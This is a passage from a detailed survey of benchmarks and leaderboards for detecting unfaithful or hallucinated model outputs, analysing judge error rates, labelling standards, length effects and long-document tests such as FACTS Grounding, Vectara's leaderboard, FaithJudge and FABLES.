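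The annotators applied a strict standard. In one example from the guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. That is true, but the article mentions only his name and remarks, so the annotators had to mark the sentence "not mentioned".

All the detectors did worse on long contexts. For contexts under 1,000 characters, F1 was 72.5% for the fine-tuned model, 73.9% for SelfCheckGPT and 71.2% for the Claude judge. For contexts over 5,000 characters (only a few pages), it was 50.4%, 50.8% and 62.1%, respectively. Some of the drop may come from a different share of errors among the long items, since F1 depends on that share, but the judge's F1 fell the least. The fine-tuned model was at a disadvantage because the researchers had to drop the longest 16% of its training examples. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal signals, could not process 14–22% of the responses.

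TRIVIA+ also provides a direct test of what happens when a language model supplies the answer key. Chen and colleagues scored four detectors against labels from a language model and against the human labels:

| Detector | F1 on the model's labels | F1 on the human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude judge with three examples in its prompt | 92.9% | 69.2% |
| Claude judge with an automatically improved prompt | 91.2% | 67.0% |
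| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 70.8% | 66.3% |

The four detectors' scores differ by at most three points on the human labels but by up to 22 points on the model's labels. The model's labels were 74.9% accurate, the same as the plain Claude judge, so they were almost certainly that judge's verdicts. The two top-scoring detectors are the same judge with a different prompt, and they scored above 90% largely because they made the same mistakes. This could happen on any test set labeled by a language model if a closely related model is among the detectors.

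TRIVIA+ has gaps of its own. It covers only question answering, and the models behind its responses are dated.

### Describing errors in words

Most of these benchmarks check whether a detector gives the right verdict, which it can do for the wrong reason. RAGTruth's marked spans are more demanding, but two people can mark the same error differently. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses written descriptions of errors instead of marked spans.

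Their main example is a text about Philips, which sold over 250,000 units on Amazon. The police then investigated the company for a month and let it carry on. The summary has three errors. It says that Amazon had "a record number of sales", that Amazon was investigated for a month, and that it was "ordered by the police to cease operations". An annotator could mark the first error as "record", "record number" or "record number of sales". Marking "ordered by the police to cease operations" wouldn't show whether the order was wrong or just who gave it. A description can state exactly that the summary says the police shut the company down, while the text says they allowed it to continue.

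The resulting benchmark, FINAL, is based on DeFacto, a set of news summaries for which people had already explained the errors. The researchers could use only a quarter of those explanations unchanged, because many combined several errors and others were vague or wrong. They rewrote the explanations as one description per error. They then had a language model suggest errors that people had missed, and judged each suggestion themselves. The number of errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, and 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent turned out to contain an error. After the researchers removed 181 examples that they couldn't decide on, 1,405 summaries remained.

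A detector has to list every error in a summary, and a language model compares the detector's list with the reference list. The best of four models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B, reached an F1 of 67%. All four are now outdated. They often reported omissions, although the prompt told them to check only what was in the summary. They also overlooked true information that was not in the source document, apparently because it matched what they had learned in training. A model with more knowledge might make the second mistake more often.

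FINAL avoids disputes about where a span begins, but it needs another model to determine whether two descriptions refer to the same error. The researchers checked that model's output against human decisions, and anyone who uses a different model would have to repeat the check.

### Choosing a detector for a new domain

An insurer that wants to check a chatbot's answers against its policy documents could use the leaderboard to make a shortlist, preferably from scores on the datasets that most resemble those answers. Rankings can differ between datasets. Nimble is well ahead of GauntletScore on Wikipedia claims with cited pages (87.1% against 81.9%) but well behind on whole news summaries (67.6% against 76.5%). A general model with a careful prompt also belongs on the shortlist, especially for long documents.

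Some detectors may be too expensive to use. LLM-AggreFact estimates that running its test could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model. Batching reduces the difference. On TofuEval, having GPT-4 judge all the sentences of a summary in one call cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72 and left accuracy about the same.

The insurer then needs labelled answers from its own chatbot. The results on HaluEval and TRIVIA+ show how misleading it can be to prompt a model to write wrong answers or to supply the labels, though either would be cheaper. Before they start, the annotators need a written rule for labelling ordinary inferences from the documents and true claims that go beyond them. At least two people should label each answer.

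The number of unfaithful answers in the sample limits how precisely the insurer can measure recall. With 50 unfaithful answers, a measured recall of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If 5% of the chatbot's answers are unfaithful, finding 50 means reading about 1,000. But to learn which of two detectors makes fewer mistakes, the annotators only have to read the answers on which the detectors disagree, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. The annotators would still need a random sample to find the unfaithful answers that both detectors miss.

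The sample should include some difficult cases: unsupported claims that copy most of a policy's wording, supported claims that paraphrase it, and claims that combine distant clauses. A detector that splits the policy into small chunks would miss that an exclusion on page 30 reverses a promise on page 2.

The same detector can need different thresholds for different jobs. If it blocks answers before customers see them, the insurer has to weigh missed errors against needless refusals, and should look at recall and false alarms separately. If the insurer wants to track how often the chatbot hallucinates, it should set the threshold so that the estimated rate matches the rate in the human labels.

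When the insurer replaces the chatbot's model, it should also label some of the new model's answers, because a lower hallucination rate might only mean that the new model copies more of the policy's wording.

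## Leaderboards that rank models by faithfulness

Most people choosing a model look at a leaderboard rather than label a thousand answers themselves. Google and Vectara run two widely used leaderboards, and both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Google's own models compete on its leaderboard, and Vectara sells the detector that produces its rankings. The detectors behind both leaderboards also make enough mistakes that readers can't treat a score as the share of faithful answers.

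### FACTS Grounding

Contractors wrote the 1,719 requests in Google's FACTS Grounding and paired each with a document from the web. The documents average 2,500 tokens, or a few pages, and the longest have 32,000. They cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. In one request, a user asks how window-washing robots work and how they will affect people who wash windows now. Jacovi and colleagues removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a difficult contract.

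Developers can see 860 of the requests. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, keeps the other 859 private so that nobody can train on them. It also runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

In the first version, the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt chosen for the first two has the judge label each sentence of a response. Its example uses a context in which apples are red and bananas are yellow:

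| Sentence in the response | Label |
|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support |

One contradictory or unsupported claim fails the whole response, and the leaderboard averages the three judges' pass rates.

A second check fails evasive responses, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user asked for the main reasons revenue fell. It lowered scores by 1–5%. The check is probably too lenient. A response fails only if all three judges call it evasive, and on a set of 450 labelled responses, the judges appear to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the evasive ones. At those rates, the check would catch at most 19% of them. Jacovi and colleagues chose to require a unanimous verdict so that the check would remove only the worst responses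 and keep the focus on grounding.

The leaderboard uses three judges because models tend to favour their own writing. The judges rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average, which would add about one point to a model's score after averaging with the other two judges. The judges differed much more in strictness. Of o1-preview's responses to the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% and GPT-4o passed 50.1%. This difference affects the ranking less because the same three judges score every model.

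### Version 2 and its scores

Cheng and colleagues kept the requests for version 2 but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and made small changes to the prompt. Scores fell sharply. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from the old judges. Under the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 74.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.9%. Version 1 and version 2 scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

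These are some of the version 2 scores from December 2025. The last column is the headline "FACTS Score", which averages grounding with tests of image questions, memory and web search:

| Model | Grounding | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
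| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 50.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 37.6% |

The margins of error on the grounding scores are two to three points, so second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. The headline score is a poor guide for someone who needs a model to stick to documents, because o3 has a higher headline score than Claude Opus 4.5 but trails it by 26 points on grounding.

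Newer models didn't reliably score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The companies have since replaced all of these models, and the table predates GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Given those two drops, the current models may not score at least as well as their predecessors.

### How often the FACTS judges are wrong

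Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 responses with human labels. They published each judge's accuracy, precision and recall, from which one can work out the underlying counts. People had labelled 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded:

| Judge | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 249 of 252 (99%) | 10 of 68 (15%) |
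| GPT-4o (version 1) | 223 (88%) | 20 (29%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 198 (79%) | 19 (28%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 210 (83%) | 33 (49%) |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 183 (73%) | 46 (68%) |

The old judges accepted most of the ungrounded responses, so replacing them was clearly right. The new ones are still not very good, since Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

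If a model wrote only grounded responses and the judges made errors at the rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 83.3% of the responses and GPT-5 would pass 72.6%, so the model would score about 78%. On this calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% is close to the highest score any model could get, and this part of the benchmark suite would have little of the "considerable headroom" that Cheng and colleagues see in the suite.

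The calculation holds only if the error rates also apply to other models' responses, which there is good reason to doubt. At these rates, a model that never wrote a grounded response would still score about 42%, because the two judges pass 51% and 32% of ungrounded responses. Yet o3 scored only 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. The check for evasive responses lowers scores by a few points, which might explain o3's score but probably not o4-mini's. The adjusted-counts formula from the previous section raises the same doubt, because it puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's true rate of grounded responses at a believable 90% or so but o3's at an impossible −16%.

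The judges must therefore have caught a larger share of the bad responses from those two models than they did in the test, possibly because a response with six unsupported claims gives a judge six chances to notice one. The rate of false alarms could also differ between models, in which case the ceiling isn't 78% for all of them. It may even be higher than 78% for every model, because the human labels contain mistakes. Annotators often overlook errors, so some of the 69 responses that they labeled grounded but GPT-5 rejected may have been ungrounded.

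Version 1 probably also had a ceiling near 89%, because the three judges passed only that share of grounded responses, on average, in the test Jacovi and colleagues ran to choose its prompts. LLM Stats lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, which would have left a better model almost no room to score higher.

The old judges also did much worse on the newer test. GPT-4o accepted 32% of the ungrounded responses in the first test and 71% in the second. If the second set came from stronger models, their errors may be harder to spot. Any leaderboard with fixed judges would then miss a larger share of ungrounded responses as models improve.

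### Why long answers fail more often

Because a single bad claim fails a response in FACTS Grounding, a model that writes more has more chances to fail. If errors are independent, these are the shares of responses that fail:

| Claims in the response | 1% of claims unfaithful | 2% of claims unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% |
| 40 | 33% | 55% |

When a single unfaithful claim fails the whole response, a model that writes 40 claims per response needs about half the error rate per claim to tie with one that writes 20. A model with a lower error rate can therefore easily rank below one that writes shorter responses. For example, a model with 1.2% of claims unfaithful and 30 claims per response fails 30% of the time, while a model with 2% unfaithful and 10 claims per response fails 18% of the time.

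Real errors aren't independent. A model that misreads a table in the supplied document may get five claims wrong in the same response. Errors that cluster this way affect fewer responses than the same number spread out, so the effect of length is smaller than in the table, though it doesn't disappear.

Whether a leaderboard should correct for response length depends on the use. If a lawyer has to withdraw a memo over one invented claim, the failure rate per response is the right measure, and a longer memo is riskier. For someone choosing between models that will write to a fixed length, the rate per claim would be more useful. The FACTS results table has neither claim counts nor response lengths, so readers can't tell how much of o3's low score comes from writing more.

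### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models on how faithfully they summarise a passage. Its classifier, HHEM, scores each summary, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. The leaderboard also publishes the average length of each model's summaries.

The first set of about 1,000 articles came from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by researchers at Vectara and several universities, reports that the median length was 217 words and that a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer, which left models little to get wrong when summarising them.

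By August 2025, the leading models had bunched up near zero. A copy of the leaderboard from that month at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, begins like this:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average summary, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntGroup Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 |
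| o3-mini, high reasoning | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Vectara Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9% | 100.0% | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

The first- and fifth-place models are about three summaries apart, which is far too few to rank them. Vectara's own model is in fifth place.

The rates themselves were probably too low. *FaithBench*, the set of hard summaries with graded human labels, took its passages from this same collection of articles. People found unwanted hallucinations in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries of those 75 passages, or about 30 summaries. Even if GPT-4o had made no mistakes on the other articles, that would be about 3% of the whole collection. The models in the table are different and may be better, but GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations of the ten models in *FaithBench*. The rates under 1% are more likely due to HHEM missing many hallucinations, as it did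 on the relabelled RAGTruth answers, where it caught only about a quarter of the flawed ones.

Vectara replaced the articles in its leaderboard in late 2025. The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens each, in ten fields including law, medicine and finance. About half are easy reading, such as a first-person news feature on panic attacks, and the rest are harder, such as a processor manual that explains which pins determine the boot order. Vectara keeps the articles private and now grades with the commercial version of HHEM instead of the open one.

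Hallucination rates rose a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Rates were higher on the difficult articles and generally increased with article length. With so many articles, the sampling error on a 10% rate is less than one percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty is about whether HHEM's classifications are correct.

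The new prompt caps a summary at 20% of the article's length and tells the model not to infer anything. The cap limits how much a wordy model can lower its own score, though a 20% summary of a long article can still contain dozens of claims. The ban on inference makes the task unusually strict. Changing "2 hours 45 minutes" to "almost 3 hours" arguably breaks the rules, while stringing together sentences from the article is safe. The Vectara paper concedes that a system that merely copied the article would never hallucinate.

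Models may also decline to summarise an article by replying with a set sentence. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate separately. Kimi K2's hallucination rate of 1.1% therefore covers only the nine-tenths of articles it summarised. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models excludes any with an answer rate below 95%, a sensible guard against models that score well by refusing.

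Vectara's announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and another Vectara product, which corrects hallucinations. A leaderboard on which well-known models fail 10% of the time helps advertise both products. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Vectara's researchers have written frankly about HHEM's limits, but outsiders can't easily check the results because the articles are private and the grader is commercial.

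### FaithJudge

The same paper introduces a better grader, FaithJudge. It is a language model that sees how people labelled other responses to the same document before it judges a new one. For a *FaithBench* article, the prompt includes:

1. the article;
2. summaries of it by other models;
3. the spans that annotators marked in those summaries, with the relevant parts of the article and the grade for each span (unwanted, benign or questionable);
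4. the new summary to be judged.

Models often get the same details of a document wrong. If annotators marked three earlier summaries as confusing the number of passengers with the number of people who fell ill, the judge can check a new summary for that mistake. The annotations also show how strict these annotators are, for example whether they accept "almost 3 hours".

To test the method, the researchers hid the labels for one summary at a time and showed the judge the other nine as labelled examples. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The next best method, the same model with the FACTS Grounding prompt, reached 68.8%, so the labelled examples added about 15 points. These figures cover only the summaries that people judged consistent or clearly bad. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 bad ones and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. On the benign and questionable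 summaries, which people also disagree about, its verdicts were close to chance.

FaithJudge's rankings also agreed more closely with the human labels than those of Vectara's old leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the old leaderboard ordered 16 differently from the human labels, and FaithJudge ordered six differently. This comparison counts every kind of addition as a hallucination, including benign ones.

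The test slightly overstates FaithJudge's accuracy because the nine example summaries and the tenth had the same annotators and came from models of the same generation. A new model may make mistakes that none of the old summaries contain, which would make the examples less helpful. The method also works only for documents that people have already annotated, so it can't be used on new articles to keep the leaderboard current.

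The FaithJudge leaderboard adds questions, summaries and Yelp overviews from RAGTruth to the *FaithBench* articles. It uses only RAGTruth documents on which at least one earlier model had hallucinated, which makes the set harder than ordinary use. RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors, and a judge that learns from their labels may miss the same kinds of error.

These are some of the hallucination rates on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025):

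| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |

The percentages are consistent with 511 responses per model. With that many responses, a rate of 16% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 are effectively tied. The two Gemini models' scores differ by two responses.

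FaithJudge's false-alarm rate on *FaithBench* can't carry over to the leaderboard. It flagged 13% of the consistent summaries in *FaithBench*, but only about 6% of all Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses on the leaderboard. A lower rate is to be expected on more ordinary material, because *FaithBench* consists of cases that confuse detectors.

Using o3-mini as the only judge again raises concern about self-preference. The researchers tried two other judges and found little sign of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated o3-mini slightly above itself, marking 29 of o3-mini's responses as hallucinated and 31 of its own. Both o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

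### Comparing the leaderboards

The same model can have very different numbers on different leaderboards. To make the scores comparable in direction, this table gives the share of responses that failed. For FACTS Grounding, that includes evasive ones:

| Model | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Vectara, new articles | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | – | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | – | 6% |
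| GPT-5 | 30% | over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 45% | over 10% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | – | 12% |

GPT-4.1 fails more than half the time by one measure and about an eighth of the time by another. FACTS Grounding requires long answers, and its judges reject many good ones, so a high failure rate is expected there. A model's hallucination rate means very little without the name and version of the leaderboard it came from.

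Models' rankings vary less between leaderboards than their scores do. FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge both place the two Gemini 2.5 models well ahead of GPT-4.1, although they use different documents and judges. The FACTS panel included a Google judge, but Google's models also came first on FaithJudge, which had none, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain their lead.

### Do reasoning models do worse?

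Several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have done badly on these leaderboards. In the first FACTS Grounding results, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were the bottom two of nine models, at about 62%, while every other model scored above 70%. In version 2, o3 and o4-mini were the bottom two of 15. Vectara points out that Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all hallucinated in more than 10% of summaries on its new articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the lowest hallucination rates, not far above that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

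Reasoning models may fail more often because they spend thousands of words drawing conclusions and then put some of them in the summary, even though Vectara's prompt forbids inference. Some of these conclusions will be wrong, and a strict grader may reject even the sound ones. If reasoning models also write longer answers, that alone will make them fail more often.

But the evidence against a general penalty for reasoning is about as strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had the best score on FACTS Grounding version 2. GPT-5, which also reasons, beat GPT-4.1, which doesn't, by 24 points. On FaithJudge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did better than GPT-4o. o3-mini also tied for third on the old Vectara leaderboard, so reasoning models looked excellent on short news articles and, a few months later, poor on long technical ones.

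A narrower pattern fits the results best. OpenAI's early reasoning models did badly on the long answers in FACTS Grounding, but GPT-5 mostly did not. Reasoning models from five companies had high hallucination rates on Vectara's harder summaries, though HHEM's scores are the only evidence that those summaries were bad. People could read a few hundred of them to find out whether the models were making things up or drawing fair conclusions that HHEM flags as unsupported.

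Comparisons between different models can't settle how reasoning affects faithfulness, because models such as GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in much more than reasoning. Many recent models let the user adjust the amount of reasoning. Running one of them at several settings on the same documents, while keeping answer length roughly constant, would isolate the effect of reasoning far better than any ranking can.

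## Long documents and many retrieved passages

A model that summarises a novel or answers from 100 reports can make mistakes that are unlikely with a one-page context. It can overlook the only relevant passage, merge facts from distant chapters, or take a figure from a report that closely resembles the right one. Its output is also harder to check. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence in the document was the slowest part of labelling, and a novel has far more places to look. To reject a claim that two characters quarrel, a labeller may have to know that they don't quarrel anywhere in the book. Length also affects automatic detectors, whose scores on TRIVIA+ fell once contexts exceeded only a few pages.

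### Readers who already knew the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided paying people to read whole books by hiring ones who had already read them for pleasure. The 14 readers covered 26 works of fiction, averaging 121,000 tokens. All the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models summarised each book in parts and then merged the partial summaries. GPT-4 split the results into 3,158 claims, which the readers labelled, quoting evidence from the book where they could:

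| Model | Tokens per part | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

(The readers couldn't verify the remaining claims.) All five models are long obsolete. Only five of the 130 summaries were faithful in every claim.

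Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or the state of a character or relationship, and readers needed indirect reasoning to refute half of them. In one summary, a mother discovers that someone has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts the thief. The reader objected that she never does. Some models also mixed up characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedications at the back of the book.

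Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the readers, using 723 claims from seven of the books, of which 69 were unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on the unfaithful claims was 17% with no evidence, the same as flagging every claim would give. It rose to 25% with five retrieved passages, 26% with the quotations the readers had picked, and 39% with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus reached 58% with the whole book. The readers' quotations probably helped little because they were short and made sense mainly to someone who remembered the rest of the story. Some claims also can't be checked against a single passage. One reader knew at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a quotation that proved it.

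Readers also complained that summaries left out important things. The share of summaries with this complaint ranged from 52% for Claude 3 Opus to 85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The definition used here doesn't count omissions as unfaithful, so a model can score high on faithfulness and still summarize the book poorly.

### Newer tests on books

*VeriTrail* (2025) reuses 22 of the FABLES books but removes duplicate claims and writes new higher-level summaries. In this version, 12% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's claims were not fully supported, compared with the 24% that FABLES readers had called unfaithful or partly supported. The two figures describe different summaries, but a gap that large suggests caution in comparing error rates across versions of a dataset. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to label each summary sentence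 against an excerpt of the novel. It instructs the model to count reasonable inferences as faithful, which is more lenient than many of the standards described earlier.

*LongNovel* (2026) tests the checkers at four lengths. Its 600 test summaries cover stretches of Chinese novels and English book chapters, and half of them contain hallucinations. Some of the errors come from models that were simply summarising. The others are artificial, made by having a model rewrite a good summary to include, say, a wrong name or a reversed cause. These are the balanced accuracies:

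| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on LongNovel | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

The best checker did slightly better on the longest texts, contrary to the paper's conclusion that performance declines with length. GPT-5.2's drop at 100,000 tokens could be chance, because there are only 100 summaries at that length and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 82%. Small models' performance did fall sharply with length. Llama 3.1 8B got nothing right at 64,000 tokens or above, because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of checking the one it was given.

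Much of the gain from training may come from the artificial errors. When the researchers trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on summaries that models had written naturally, its accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose from 56.8% to 57.7%. Adding the artificial errors to the training data raised it to 77.3%. The model may have learned what those errors look like, as detectors did on HaluEval.

Breaking the task into small pieces did not reliably help. At 64,000 tokens, the older DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 68% to 51% when it compared short pieces of each summary with retrieved parts of the novel. A summary failed if any piece failed, so false alarms on individual pieces added up.

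### Facts planted in 100 documents

Another way around the reading problem is to write the documents from a known list of facts. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) had language models generate ten collections of about 100 news articles or conversations each. The collections average 93,000 tokens, and each fact on the list appears in at least five documents. The system under test must summarise what a collection contains on one topic, in a given number of bullet points, and cite every document that contains each fact.

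Suppose that five documents mention a student who recommends a break after every 25 minutes of study. A summary includes this but cites only one of the five, along with one wrong document. Citation precision is 1/2 and recall 1/5, for an F1 of 29%. The summary half covers a second fact, with a citation F1 of 73%, and misses a third. The joint score multiplies coverage by citation F1 for each fact and takes the average:

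(1 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.73 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.22.

The leading models of 2024 either read the whole collection or received about 15,000 tokens chosen by a retriever:

| Model | Coverage, everything | Citation, everything | Coverage, best retriever | Citation, best retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2% | 22.3% | 76.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 16.2% | 70.4% | 41.3% |

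Giving the models all the documents instead of only the relevant ones hardly changed which facts they found, but two of the three became much worse at identifying where the facts came from. Two people who wrote ten summaries between them, using only the relevant documents, scored 74.5% for coverage and 73.9% for citation. Under the same condition, Claude 3 Opus scored higher on coverage (81.4%), but no model scored above 64.1% for citation.

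These scores don't directly measure unsupported content. An invented bullet point gets no credit because it matches no planted fact, but it isn't penalised either. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) measured unsupported content in *From Single to Multi*, using two to ten of the same documents at a time. They counted a bullet as hallucinated if it matched no planted fact on the requested topic. By this measure, 20–45% of bullets about news and 52–75% of bullets about conversations were hallucinated, depending on the model and the number of documents.

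The label is misleading, because most of the errors the researchers found when they read more than 700 bullets were platitudes, repetitions or points about another topic. In the news summaries, fabrications were at most 9% of any model's errors, and distorted details were between 9% and 36%. Extra documents mainly made the summaries less complete in these tests. As the number of documents grew from two to ten, the models missed more of the planted facts, but the share of bad bullets rose noticeably only for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

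### Is the middle of the input less safe?

As Eliav (2026) recounts in *Prompt Design at Scale*, Nelson Liu and colleagues tested six model families for *Lost in the Middle* (2023) and found a U-shaped curve, with models retrieving information best when it was near the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. The finding concerns locating an answer, and a model that overlooks the middle of a report might just leave it out of the summary rather than misstate it.

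Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether faithfulness follows the same curve. They scored each summary sentence against every input document with MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter model, then assigned the sentence's highest score to the position of the document that produced it. On four of six datasets, most models had lower scores for the middle documents.

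That method has trouble with the errors that matter. An invented sentence doesn't come from any document, so it counts against whichever one it most resembles. A correct sentence that combines two documents gets a low score because neither supports all of it. The detector was also weak on long inputs, with a balanced accuracy of 63.3% on eight human-labelled datasets, compared with 64.1% for GPT-4o reading everything at once.

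Moving the documents around is a better test. Wan and colleagues placed the most important ones at the start, middle or end and had GPT-4o summarise each version. These are the automatic faithfulness scores:

| Dataset | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
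| Summary of a Haystack | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position on only two of the five, and it was the best on the first two. Position mattered most on the longest inputs, where scores were 22 points higher for the end than for the start.

Whether the relevant documents are scattered may matter as much as their position. In a similar test by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o's joint score was 13.8 with all the relevant documents at the start, 24.1 with them at the end and 11.4 with them in random order. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worst with random order. The joint score includes citations, so the reason may just be that documents placed together are easier to cite.

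Wan and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Telling the model which part to focus on helped a little. Summarising each document separately and merging the results, as in FABLES, lowered the faithfulness scores.

### Near misses and irrelevant documents

Retrievers often return passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. Earlier work cited in *The Distracting Effect* (2025) found that such passages make answers worse, while random ones don't. But adding any passage also lengthens the context, so a fair comparison has to keep the length the same.

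Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, did this with 270 questions about long documents such as financial reports and academic papers. Each model answered from the right document alone, then with two or four similar documents added, and then with two or four random ones of similar length. The larger contexts were about 370,000 characters long. A language model marked the answers, and these are the shares it marked correct:

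| Model | Right document alone | 2 similar added | 2 random added | 4 similar added | 4 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Adding similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by three or four points more than adding random ones, a statistically significant difference when both context sizes are pooled. The other two models showed no consistent difference. Similar documents are evidently a modest problem for these models, at least with four extra documents.

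The test marks "Not answerable" as wrong along with every other wrong answer, so it can't separate lost accuracy from unsupported content. A model that answers "Not answerable" has invented nothing, while one that reports last year's profit from another company's accounts has made an unfaithful claim. A detector could easily miss that claim, because the number is in one of the supplied documents.

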